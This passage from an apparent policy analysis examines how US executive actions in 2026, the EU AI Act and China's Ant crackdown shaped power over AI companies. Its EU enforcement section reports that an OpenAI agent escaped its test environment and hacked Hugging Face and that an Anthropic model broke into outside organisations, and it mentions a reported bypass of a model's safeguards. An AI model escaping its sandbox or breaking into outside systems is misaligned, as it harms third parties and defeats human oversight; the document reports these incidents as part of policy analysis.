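Block and Lindblom thought that governments hesitate to alarm investors even when the state owns no shares. To show how much the United States depends on AI investment, Chen cites Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama. Furman calculated that without data centres and information technology, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025.

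Furman's more recent estimates are far smaller. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), he puts the effect of building data centres at about 0.3% of GDP so far, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The older figure subtracts all the investment from growth, but most of that money is spent on imports, which add nothing to American output. If a company spends $100 on a data centre and $70 of it pays for foreign equipment, GDP rises by only $30. Furman also calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

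At a normal growth rate of 2% a year, the economy adds 0.3% in about two months and 0.6% in less than four. Politicians who say the country cannot afford to regulate AI therefore have a weak case, especially since few of the proposed rules would stop construction altogether. A stock market crash would be more dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight companies with large AI activities, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A rule that made their shares fall broadly would hurt savers and pension funds at once.

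Officials also act on their beliefs about growth. Trump has boasted that AI investment makes the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world. If he believes this, he has a reason to protect the industry even if Furman is right. Local politicians also have to weigh the electricity bills and noise that residents notice. Ohio and Virginia, which once tried to attract data centres, have moved to reconsider their tax incentives.

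### States that compete for founders

A company can change its legal home by filing papers and holding a vote, which is much easier than moving a data centre. American companies choose which state's law governs relations between their managers and shareholders, whatever state they operate in. Delaware has long been the most popular choice, and it gets a large part of its budget from the companies incorporated there. Companies can therefore easily threaten to leave, and the state stands to lose revenue if they do.

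*Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), written for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, describes states' competition to be companies' legal home as a race to the bottom. In 2024 Delaware let companies give venture capital firms and other large early investors special rights over boards of directors. In 2025, after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had threatened to move their companies elsewhere, Delaware made it harder to challenge deals in which insiders have a personal interest. Andreessen Horowitz moved its legal home to Nevada anyway and encouraged other technology firms to follow. Texas, where Musk had relocated Tesla and SpaceX, now lets companies require shareholders to own as much as 3% of the stock, or $30 billion at a company worth $1 trillion, before they can sue insiders on the company's behalf.

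Anthropic's 26 October 2026 filing to go public shows how much control founders can keep. Fortune reports that the seven co-founders own a holding company whose single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote. Their control ends only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

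American companies could already issue shares with unequal votes before the recent changes in state law, so this structure did not depend on them. It also has a respectable purpose, because investors who cannot outvote the founders cannot force them to drop a costly safety measure, and the trust is meant to check the founders in turn. But the trust's powers can be amended, and public shareholders have almost no say, so giving away equity will spread Anthropic's wealth without spreading control of the company.

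The same structure limits what public ownership could achieve. If the other shares split the remaining 49.9% of the vote equally, a government that bought 5% of them would have about 2.5% of the vote, and one that bought half would have about 25%. Sanders would have to give the public's shares extra votes or override the founders' share by law. A state legislature could restrict shares with extra votes more simply, but a company could avoid the restriction by moving its legal home to another state. Only Congress could set a rule that founders could not avoid this way.

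### Redirecting state power, or withdrawing it

Chen would redirect these powers rather than reduce them. Government shareholdings could come with board seats, vetoes, worker representation or limits on buybacks, and public money could fund research that private investors neglect. He criticises the Intel deal mainly because the government paid for influence but declined to take it.

The American Action Forum replies that influence is the problem, because government directors would use companies for political purposes and companies would use those directors to obtain rules that keep competitors out. It also predicts that customers would start to ask which developer had friends in the White House instead of which had the best product. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who would rather break up the largest technology companies, put this argument more bluntly, calling big government and Big Tech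 the two worst actors in America and saying he did not want to put them together.

Chen's evidence strongly suggests that the government has the power to change how the industry develops. It gives less reason to expect a later administration to use that power to disperse control, because the next president will inherit the shares, the tariff revenue and the same hopes for growth. The free-market reply is also incomplete, because even if the government sold every share, a few companies would still own most of the computing power, and founders would still control some of those companies through special shares. Both sides should like the arrangement at Intel least, because the government profits when the share price rises and has promised to vote with the board.

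## Four uses of US executive power over AI companies in 2026

The government is a passive shareholder in Intel, but in 2026 it was much less accommodating to frontier developers. It blacklisted Anthropic, forced two of the company's models off the market for 18 days, set up a secret procedure for testing new models, and persuaded six companies to sign a safety accord. It did all of this without a new law from Congress. The four cases are good evidence of what the executive branch can do to an AI company, and some evidence of what officials want.

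### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's answer

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (weapons that kill without a human decision), and the Pentagon did not object at first. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after an 18-month review. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

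That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own, and that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

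Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to national security.

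Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Several agencies began cutting off access to Claude the same day.

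Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. At a hearing in May, a government lawyer added that Claude might contain restrictions the military did not know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Part of this argument is strong, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and an army cannot easily plan around software whose limits it does not know. But Anthropic's complaint was that the government punished it for saying no. It never disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

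### Two laws and two verdicts

Hegseth's formal decision, dated 3 March, relied on two laws. Congress passed the older one, Section 3252, because it feared attacks on military networks through the global technology industry. The other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so on 9 March Anthropic filed one lawsuit in San Francisco and another in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

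Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the government's actions while she considered the case. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and made the block permanent. She found that Anthropic did not fit Section 3252's description of an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. She also found that the law gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

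The government's whole case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, which he wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a war. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government then cited the risk of a sabotaged update instead. In the memorandum, Michael also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

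The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judicial control over how the military obtains vital technology during a war. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers "any person" who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that manipulation needs no bad motive and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough.

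| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider boycott void | Pentagon may remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' defence work |
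| Latest known step | In August, the government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold until the Washington court ruled | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October; the government opposed this on 18 November |

The two courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive but hardly about the laws. The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. Both courts cited the Pentagon's continued negotiations with Anthropic as evidence of motive. On 4 March, the day after the formal decision, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin took this to mean that Michael did not really fear sabotage. The Washington majority reasoned that officials who wanted to silence Anthropic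 would not have kept doing business with it through years of public campaigning.

The breadth of the ban suggests punishment more strongly than its timing does. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public refusal, but that was also the day the contract deadline expired. A defence ministry that has lost trust in a supplier does not need the Treasury to stop using its products, or an aircraft maker to stop using them in its payroll office.

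For now the Washington ruling matters more in practice because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out, the government needed to win only one of the two cases. Contractors may not use Claude "as part of the performance" of a defence contract. National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether this covers an accounting program that runs on Claude, so some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether, which would restore part of the boycott that Lin struck down.

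The ruling also reaches far beyond Anthropic, because by the majority's logic the government could call a software company a risk for being able to cut off customers who do not pay. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that officials could now designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions they disliked. In October, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties asked the full court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that the ruling would let any administration punish companies that fall out of favour and would discourage developers from adopting safeguards.

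Anthropic has done well since the blacklisting. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that its annual revenue rate rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, and that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order. The Pentagon agreement was worth about $100 million a year, or 0.7% of the February figure. But these numbers are weak evidence of how much harm the full ban would have done, because Lin's injunction stopped most of it after four weeks. Anthropic told the court that without the injunction it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

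By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies, including xAI and Google, on its classified systems. This fits the capital-as-power theory's prediction that rival firms gain what the blacklisted firm loses, though Anthropic lost far less than its rivals could have hoped.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Mythos to only about 50 partners, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 9 June the company released two successors that shared the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks, while Fable 5, which had more safeguards, went to the public.

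At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreigners from its Fable and Mythos models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, saying that such a broad order left it no choice. Its older models stayed available.

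The department used export controls, which normally stop sensitive goods from leaving the country. American rules also count sharing controlled technology with a foreigner on American soil as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. The controls ended on 30 June, before any court had ruled on them. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security while they were in force.

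The letter gave no details of the danger. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the method was narrow and could draw similar abilities from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted. It also said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

This was arguably a genuine security measure. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so officials had reason to worry when they heard that the safeguards on its public version could fail. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank very critical of Trump, accepts that the action may have been legitimate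 and that another administration might have done the same.

The form of the order fits this explanation less well. An American criminal could misuse the model as easily as a foreign one, yet the letter barred only foreigners. Officials may simply have used the quickest power they had. Dean Ball, who briefly worked for the same administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britons from using an American model.

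Others saw a contest between firms. The finding behind the order reportedly came from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, sells it computing power and develops competing models. If so, the order took a newly released product off the market within days based on a competitor's information, which the public had no way to check.

Amazon did not clearly stand to gain financially from the shutdown. Suppose it owned 15% of Anthropic, and the shutdown moved $100 million of Anthropic's profit to competitors. Amazon would lose $15 million through its shares. According to Menlo Ventures, OpenAI and Google receive most of what businesses spend on models other than Anthropic's. If customers moved in proportion to that spending, OpenAI would gain about $69 million and Amazon's own models at most $11 million. Amazon would also sell Anthropic less computing power. It might still have reported the flaw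 to gain influence over Anthropic or goodwill in Washington, but it could also have done so because it was worried about the flaw.

The two readings are compatible, since a rival can report a real danger for selfish reasons and officials can act on it in good faith. Telling them apart would require knowing whether officials tested the claim that other models had the same weakness. Two weeks after the letter, the government asked OpenAI to hold back a new model as well, which is some evidence against the idea that officials were only pursuing Anthropic.

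### Voluntary tests and an unpublished rulebook

On 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directed officials to write, within 60 days, a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, would decide which models the framework covered, using tests that could be classified. The order stated that it did not create any "mandatory governmental licensing" requirement.

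OpenAI's experience that month suggested otherwise. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman said publicly that he had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light", and OpenAI released the model the next day, before the framework existed.

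The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest argument that the system is voluntary in name only. It concedes that no single step amounts to a licence. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and every developer now knows that the government can withdraw a model overnight. Suppose cooperating causes a month's delay that costs a developer $100 million, while refusing carries a one in five chance of an export control that costs $1 billion. Refusing then has an expected cost of $200 million, so the developer will volunteer.

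The same pressure makes the system hard to challenge. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because Hegseth had issued a formal decision, but a developer that agrees to wait has received no order that a judge could strike down.

The administration presented the framework to companies at the White House on 4 August and said it would not publish it. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reported some of the contents. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said it defines neither term clearly. Several officials share the review, so no single agency is responsible for it. During the 30 days, even the developer's own staff may have limited access to the model.

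Forethought and others have worried that a developer could use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside knew about it. The last rule, which limits internal use, would reduce this advantage, but only briefly and only once the model was nearly ready for launch.

The framework could increase or reduce competition. It seems to leave out open models. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, as Townhall reported, and only closed ones have to wait 30 days, the gap would shrink by about a quarter. But business customers may prefer a model that the government has examined, and developers of open models don't know whether they can submit theirs. The smaller companies Nolan describes fear being put at this disadvantage.

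Opposition came from both left and right. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that parts of it might have to stay secret, but warned that rules known only to the largest companies could enable regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. The Center for American Progress also warned that a president could give his own party early access to a new model before an election, or delay a company that competes with one his family has invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the secrecy would make it hard to find out.

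A government that tests models for dangerous abilities will want to keep some of the tests secret, since publishing them could help people cheat or carry out attacks. This does not explain why the administration also withheld the definitions, the deadlines and the list of partners with early access. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress would both replace the informal licence with a formal one. Anthropic has asked for government power to block unsafe models, and wants that power to come from a law with a fair and transparent process. The Center for American Progress thinks a president may need authority to restrict a model temporarily, and would add compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court.

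### The White House accord

The fourth case was an agreement and involved no force. On 29 September, after a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside computer systems, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

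The accord sets out four layers of control inside each company:

- Technical controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment.
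- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

The accord has no basis in statute, and Trump called it "morally binding". It says only that the signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official writes that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a promise. He used to negotiate security agreements for the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies, and by law those agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

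He found the firmer word "will" only in the companies' commitment to meet regularly to establish safety standards. The accord also suggests that it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations later. Together, these passages support the charge that the signatories are writing their own future rules. Six large companies would agree on standards that suit companies of their size, and Congress might then impose those standards on everyone else. This resembles the regulatory capture that Stigler described, and the companies would not need to lobby against anyone. Their meetings could also raise the same antitrust problem as Amodei's proposal for talks about slowing down.

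The critic's account of the text is slightly too harsh. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a later sentence in which the companies say they "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. That is a promise, although it has no date or penalty. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended the accord as a significant step because every major American developer had now accepted audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks said the companies were taking responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

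The best defence of the accord is that it could start quickly and its contents are sensible. Companies know their own models best, journalists and employees can hold them to a public promise, and Congress had failed to agree on anything better. The accord is weakest on auditing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no common testing method. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the accord will recreate the arrangement under which factories in Gujarat got false pollution reports.

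The accord became more definite in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December, and that the signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. These deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has kept its word, but the companies still decide what the standards contain, and the White House named no penalty for missing a deadline.

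### The FTC opens an inquiry

A day after the signing, news broke that the Federal Trade Commission had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers since the summer. According to CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says*, the inquiry also included the evaluation group METR, and the agency planned to demand documents and make executives testify about the dangers of their products. Unlike the accord, the inquiry has a firm legal basis, because federal law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices.

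The inquiry might give the accord some force. If a company publicly promises an outside audit and does not carry one out, the FTC could punish it for deceiving its customers. But officials have shown no sign of wanting a confrontation. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing. ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* cites a New York Post report in which a senior FTC official said that the United States must win the race to superintelligence and that the agency was not telling the companies to stop.

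The inquiry is also narrow. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that it concerns risks to consumers, whereas the FTC had earlier studied the partnerships that tie OpenAI and Anthropic to Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The FTC chose this subject even though it has the most obvious mandate, of the government bodies involved in these cases, to deal with concentrated markets.

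### Speed, courts and purpose

The executive branch acted much faster than the courts. Agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's order, and Fable 5 went offline on the evening the Commerce Department's letter arrived. Lin issued her first injunction 27 days after Trump's order and 17 days after Anthropic sued, and her final ruling came five months later. The Google search case has been much slower and is still under appeal after six years.

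| Case | How quickly it took effect | What courts did | Who gained power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation | Within hours | Blocked one designation and upheld the other | The Pentagon, over the terms of military AI |
| Export controls | Within hours | Made no ruling before the controls ended | The Commerce Department, over releases |
| Testing framework | Before officials had finished writing it | Had no binding order to review | The White House and the NSA |
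| Accord | First deadlines after three months | Had no legal duty to enforce | The six signatories, over future standards |

Courts limited the first action. Without Lin's ruling, Anthropic would have lost its civilian government customers and perhaps many of its private ones. But a company needs money and time to benefit from this protection. Anthropic could run two lawsuits at once while its revenue tripled. A startup with one large government customer might not last 27 days, so it would probably accept the Pentagon's terms.

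On the public record, none of the four actions was meant to disperse power. Hegseth wanted unrestricted use of Claude. The Commerce Department wanted to keep hacking abilities away from foreigners, and the testing framework is about national security. The accord is about safety, and Trump praised it as self-policing. No official involved argued that Anthropic or any other developer had grown too large, and none proposed to reduce a company's market share or a founder's control. The framework is secret, so it might contain something on competition, but nothing of the kind has been reported.

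The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic transferred power from a private company to the executive. Hegseth's supporters could defend this as returning power to elected leaders. He said himself that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious argument about who ought to decide, but the transfer removed one check on the executive. Before the dispute, a plan to use Claude for mass surveillance would have needed the agreement of officials and a change in Anthropic's terms. Afterwards, it would need only officials who thought it lawful, though the law and the courts would remain as checks.

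Some side effects of these actions spread power a little. The Pentagon now buys from at least eight companies, and Forethought recommends using several independent suppliers of military AI to protect against coups. That protection works best when each supplier can set its own limits, so that no single set of instructions governs them all, but Hegseth's January order requires the same "any lawful use" clause in every contract. The accord's board committees could also restrain a chief executive who ignored a danger, if their members are independent of him. Officials could end either arrangement without changing any law.

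## The European Union and China compared

American officials took all four actions without a new law. The European Union (EU) has passed long statutes on AI and digital markets that provide for hearings and appeals to judges. In China, the Communist Party has authority over ministries, courts and companies. If a pattern appears in all three places, the American constitution and Donald Trump cannot be its only causes.

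### Duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It regulates AI mainly by how people use it, but a separate chapter covers developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's page on *Article 53* lists these developers' basic duties, which are to keep technical documents ready for the authorities, give companies that build on a model enough information to use it lawfully, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two unless their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

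Developers of systemic-risk models must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and report serious incidents, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. They must test whether outsiders can make the model misbehave, and reduce any risk of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control.

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules for the whole EU. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity: the office can demand documents, examine a model (including its source code), and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's page on *Article 101*. Refusing to provide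 information can bring the same fine as breaking the rules themselves.

Basing the fine on the previous year favours companies that grow fast. If a developer's sales rise fivefold in a year, 3% of last year's sales is only 0.6% of this year's. Forced withdrawal of a model is a bigger threat than the fine, because the developer would lose all its European sales of that model.

Before the Commission fines a company, it must send its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had no such hearing before Hegseth blacklisted it. But the Act does nothing about market share or founders' control, as Von Thun complained.

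### What the simplification package changed

In July 2025 more than 45 companies, including Airbus, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and the French developer Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the AI Act by two years. A spokesman answered, "There is no grace period. There is no pause," according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). In November the Commission nevertheless proposed postponing part of the law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the resulting amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the postponed rules would have applied.

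| Part of the AI Act | Change |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | Postponed 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | Postponed a year, to 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Taken out of the Act's direct high-risk rules; separate rules to follow |
| Staff training in AI | Companies must support it but no longer ensure it |
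| Sexual deepfakes of real people and child abuse material | New ban from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Duties and start of enforcement kept; AI Office supervises more systems built on them |

The effects of the postponement will last beyond the new deadlines. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start will fall under them only if its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore sell a recruitment program in November 2027 and keep it outside the rules for years. Changes to the EU's privacy law, proposed at the same time, are still being negotiated.

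### Gatekeepers and cloud services

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is better evidence that a government wants to disperse power, because its stated aim is to keep digital markets open to competitors. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies the Commission designates for particular services, usually because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and a very high turnover or market value. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of competitors, and it must let competing services work with its operating system. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated offences.

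The DMA covers search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but does not list AI models as a service. It can reach Gemini where Google builds it into Android or its search engine, but not a developer that only sells access to a model. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must open Android features to competing AI services and share search data, and whether chatbot companies qualify for that data, much the same question Judge Mehta had dealt with in Washington. In November 2025 the Commission had begun to investigate whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers even though they fell short of the usual thresholds. Of these measures, the cloud investigation comes closest to the infrastructure on which most frontier developers depend.

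*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Commission had fined Google €890 million under the DMA and Trump had responded with a threat. Christoph puts 3% of the turnover of Google's parent company at more than €9 billion, which implies annual turnover of more than €300 billion, so the fine was roughly one day's revenue. The fine's effect on concentration will depend on whether Google changes how it treats competitors.

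### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office could use its new powers from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission says on its website that informal talks with developers are its "first tool of choice". The Commission sent formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent one set to developers of the most advanced models, asking about security and outside testing, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

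The first hard case concerns tests that went wrong. In the summer an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and made formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November it sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press and that developers themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, ECO, 2026).

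Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during tests, but does once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The Act's wording gives the Commission some support, because it includes a duty, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its release. If judges side with the companies, the Act will do little about the long internal use of new models that worried Forethought.

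Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had not yet fined any developer under the general-purpose rules. Four months of enforcement is too short to call this weakness, since the Commission also imposed no fines in its first year of enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

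Staffing is a more lasting problem. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the office then added 38 people, but they have to monitor companies ranging from startups to OpenAI and DeepSeek. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 just for supervising general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several campaign groups pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

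### Whether Europe is strict because it has little to lose

A common explanation for the AI Act is that Europe has few frontier developers, so its politicians lose little by regulating other countries' companies. Block and Lindblom would expect this, since a government with little AI investment has less reason to worry about driving it away. If the explanation is right, European governments should become more lenient whenever a rule affects their own companies.

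EU member states have often favoured their own companies when regulating AI. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. France and Germany had their own model developers to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. France's public investment bank owns shares in Mistral, and in February 2025 President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. The EU's simplification package favoured European industry in a similar way. It postponed rules that affect European manufacturers, banks and employers, and gave special treatment to machinery, one of Germany's main exports. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, and most of the companies those rules affect are American. The Council, which represents the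 member states, called the package a step towards a more competitive EU.

But Mistral also has to follow the rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission kept even though Mistral had asked for a delay. France and Germany failed to keep binding duties out of the Act in 2023. In both cases they had to bargain with other member states and the European Parliament, which had no national developer to protect. The EU's structure therefore weakens the influence of home companies but does not remove it. Even where there is no home developer to protect, European officials have to consider that the American government might retaliate against other European industries.

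### Ant, Alibaba and the party

China has large technology companies, and between 2020 and 2022 it treated them more harshly than any Western government has treated its own in decades. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company that was about to raise around $34 billion in what would have been the largest share listing ever. On 24 October 2020 he told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks behaved like pawnshops and that regulators were holding back innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The Shanghai exchange stopped the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to start.

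In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its Chinese sales in 2019, for forcing merchants not to sell on competing sites. Alibaba accepted the fine and thanked the regulators. Officials then fined the delivery company Meituan, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York, and banned profit-making in much of private tutoring. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, cutting his share of the votes from more than 50% to about 6%. A share buyback that July valued Ant at $79 billion, a quarter of the value investors had expected in 2020.

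The regulators had a real case against Ant. It had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books. If 5% of the loans had failed, banks and other investors would have lost about 83 billion yuan and Ant less than 2 billion, so Ant had too little reason to lend carefully. Alibaba's exclusive contracts resembled the ones that Google later lost a court case over. But the regulators had known about Ant's lending for years, and they stopped its listing ten days after Ma's speech.

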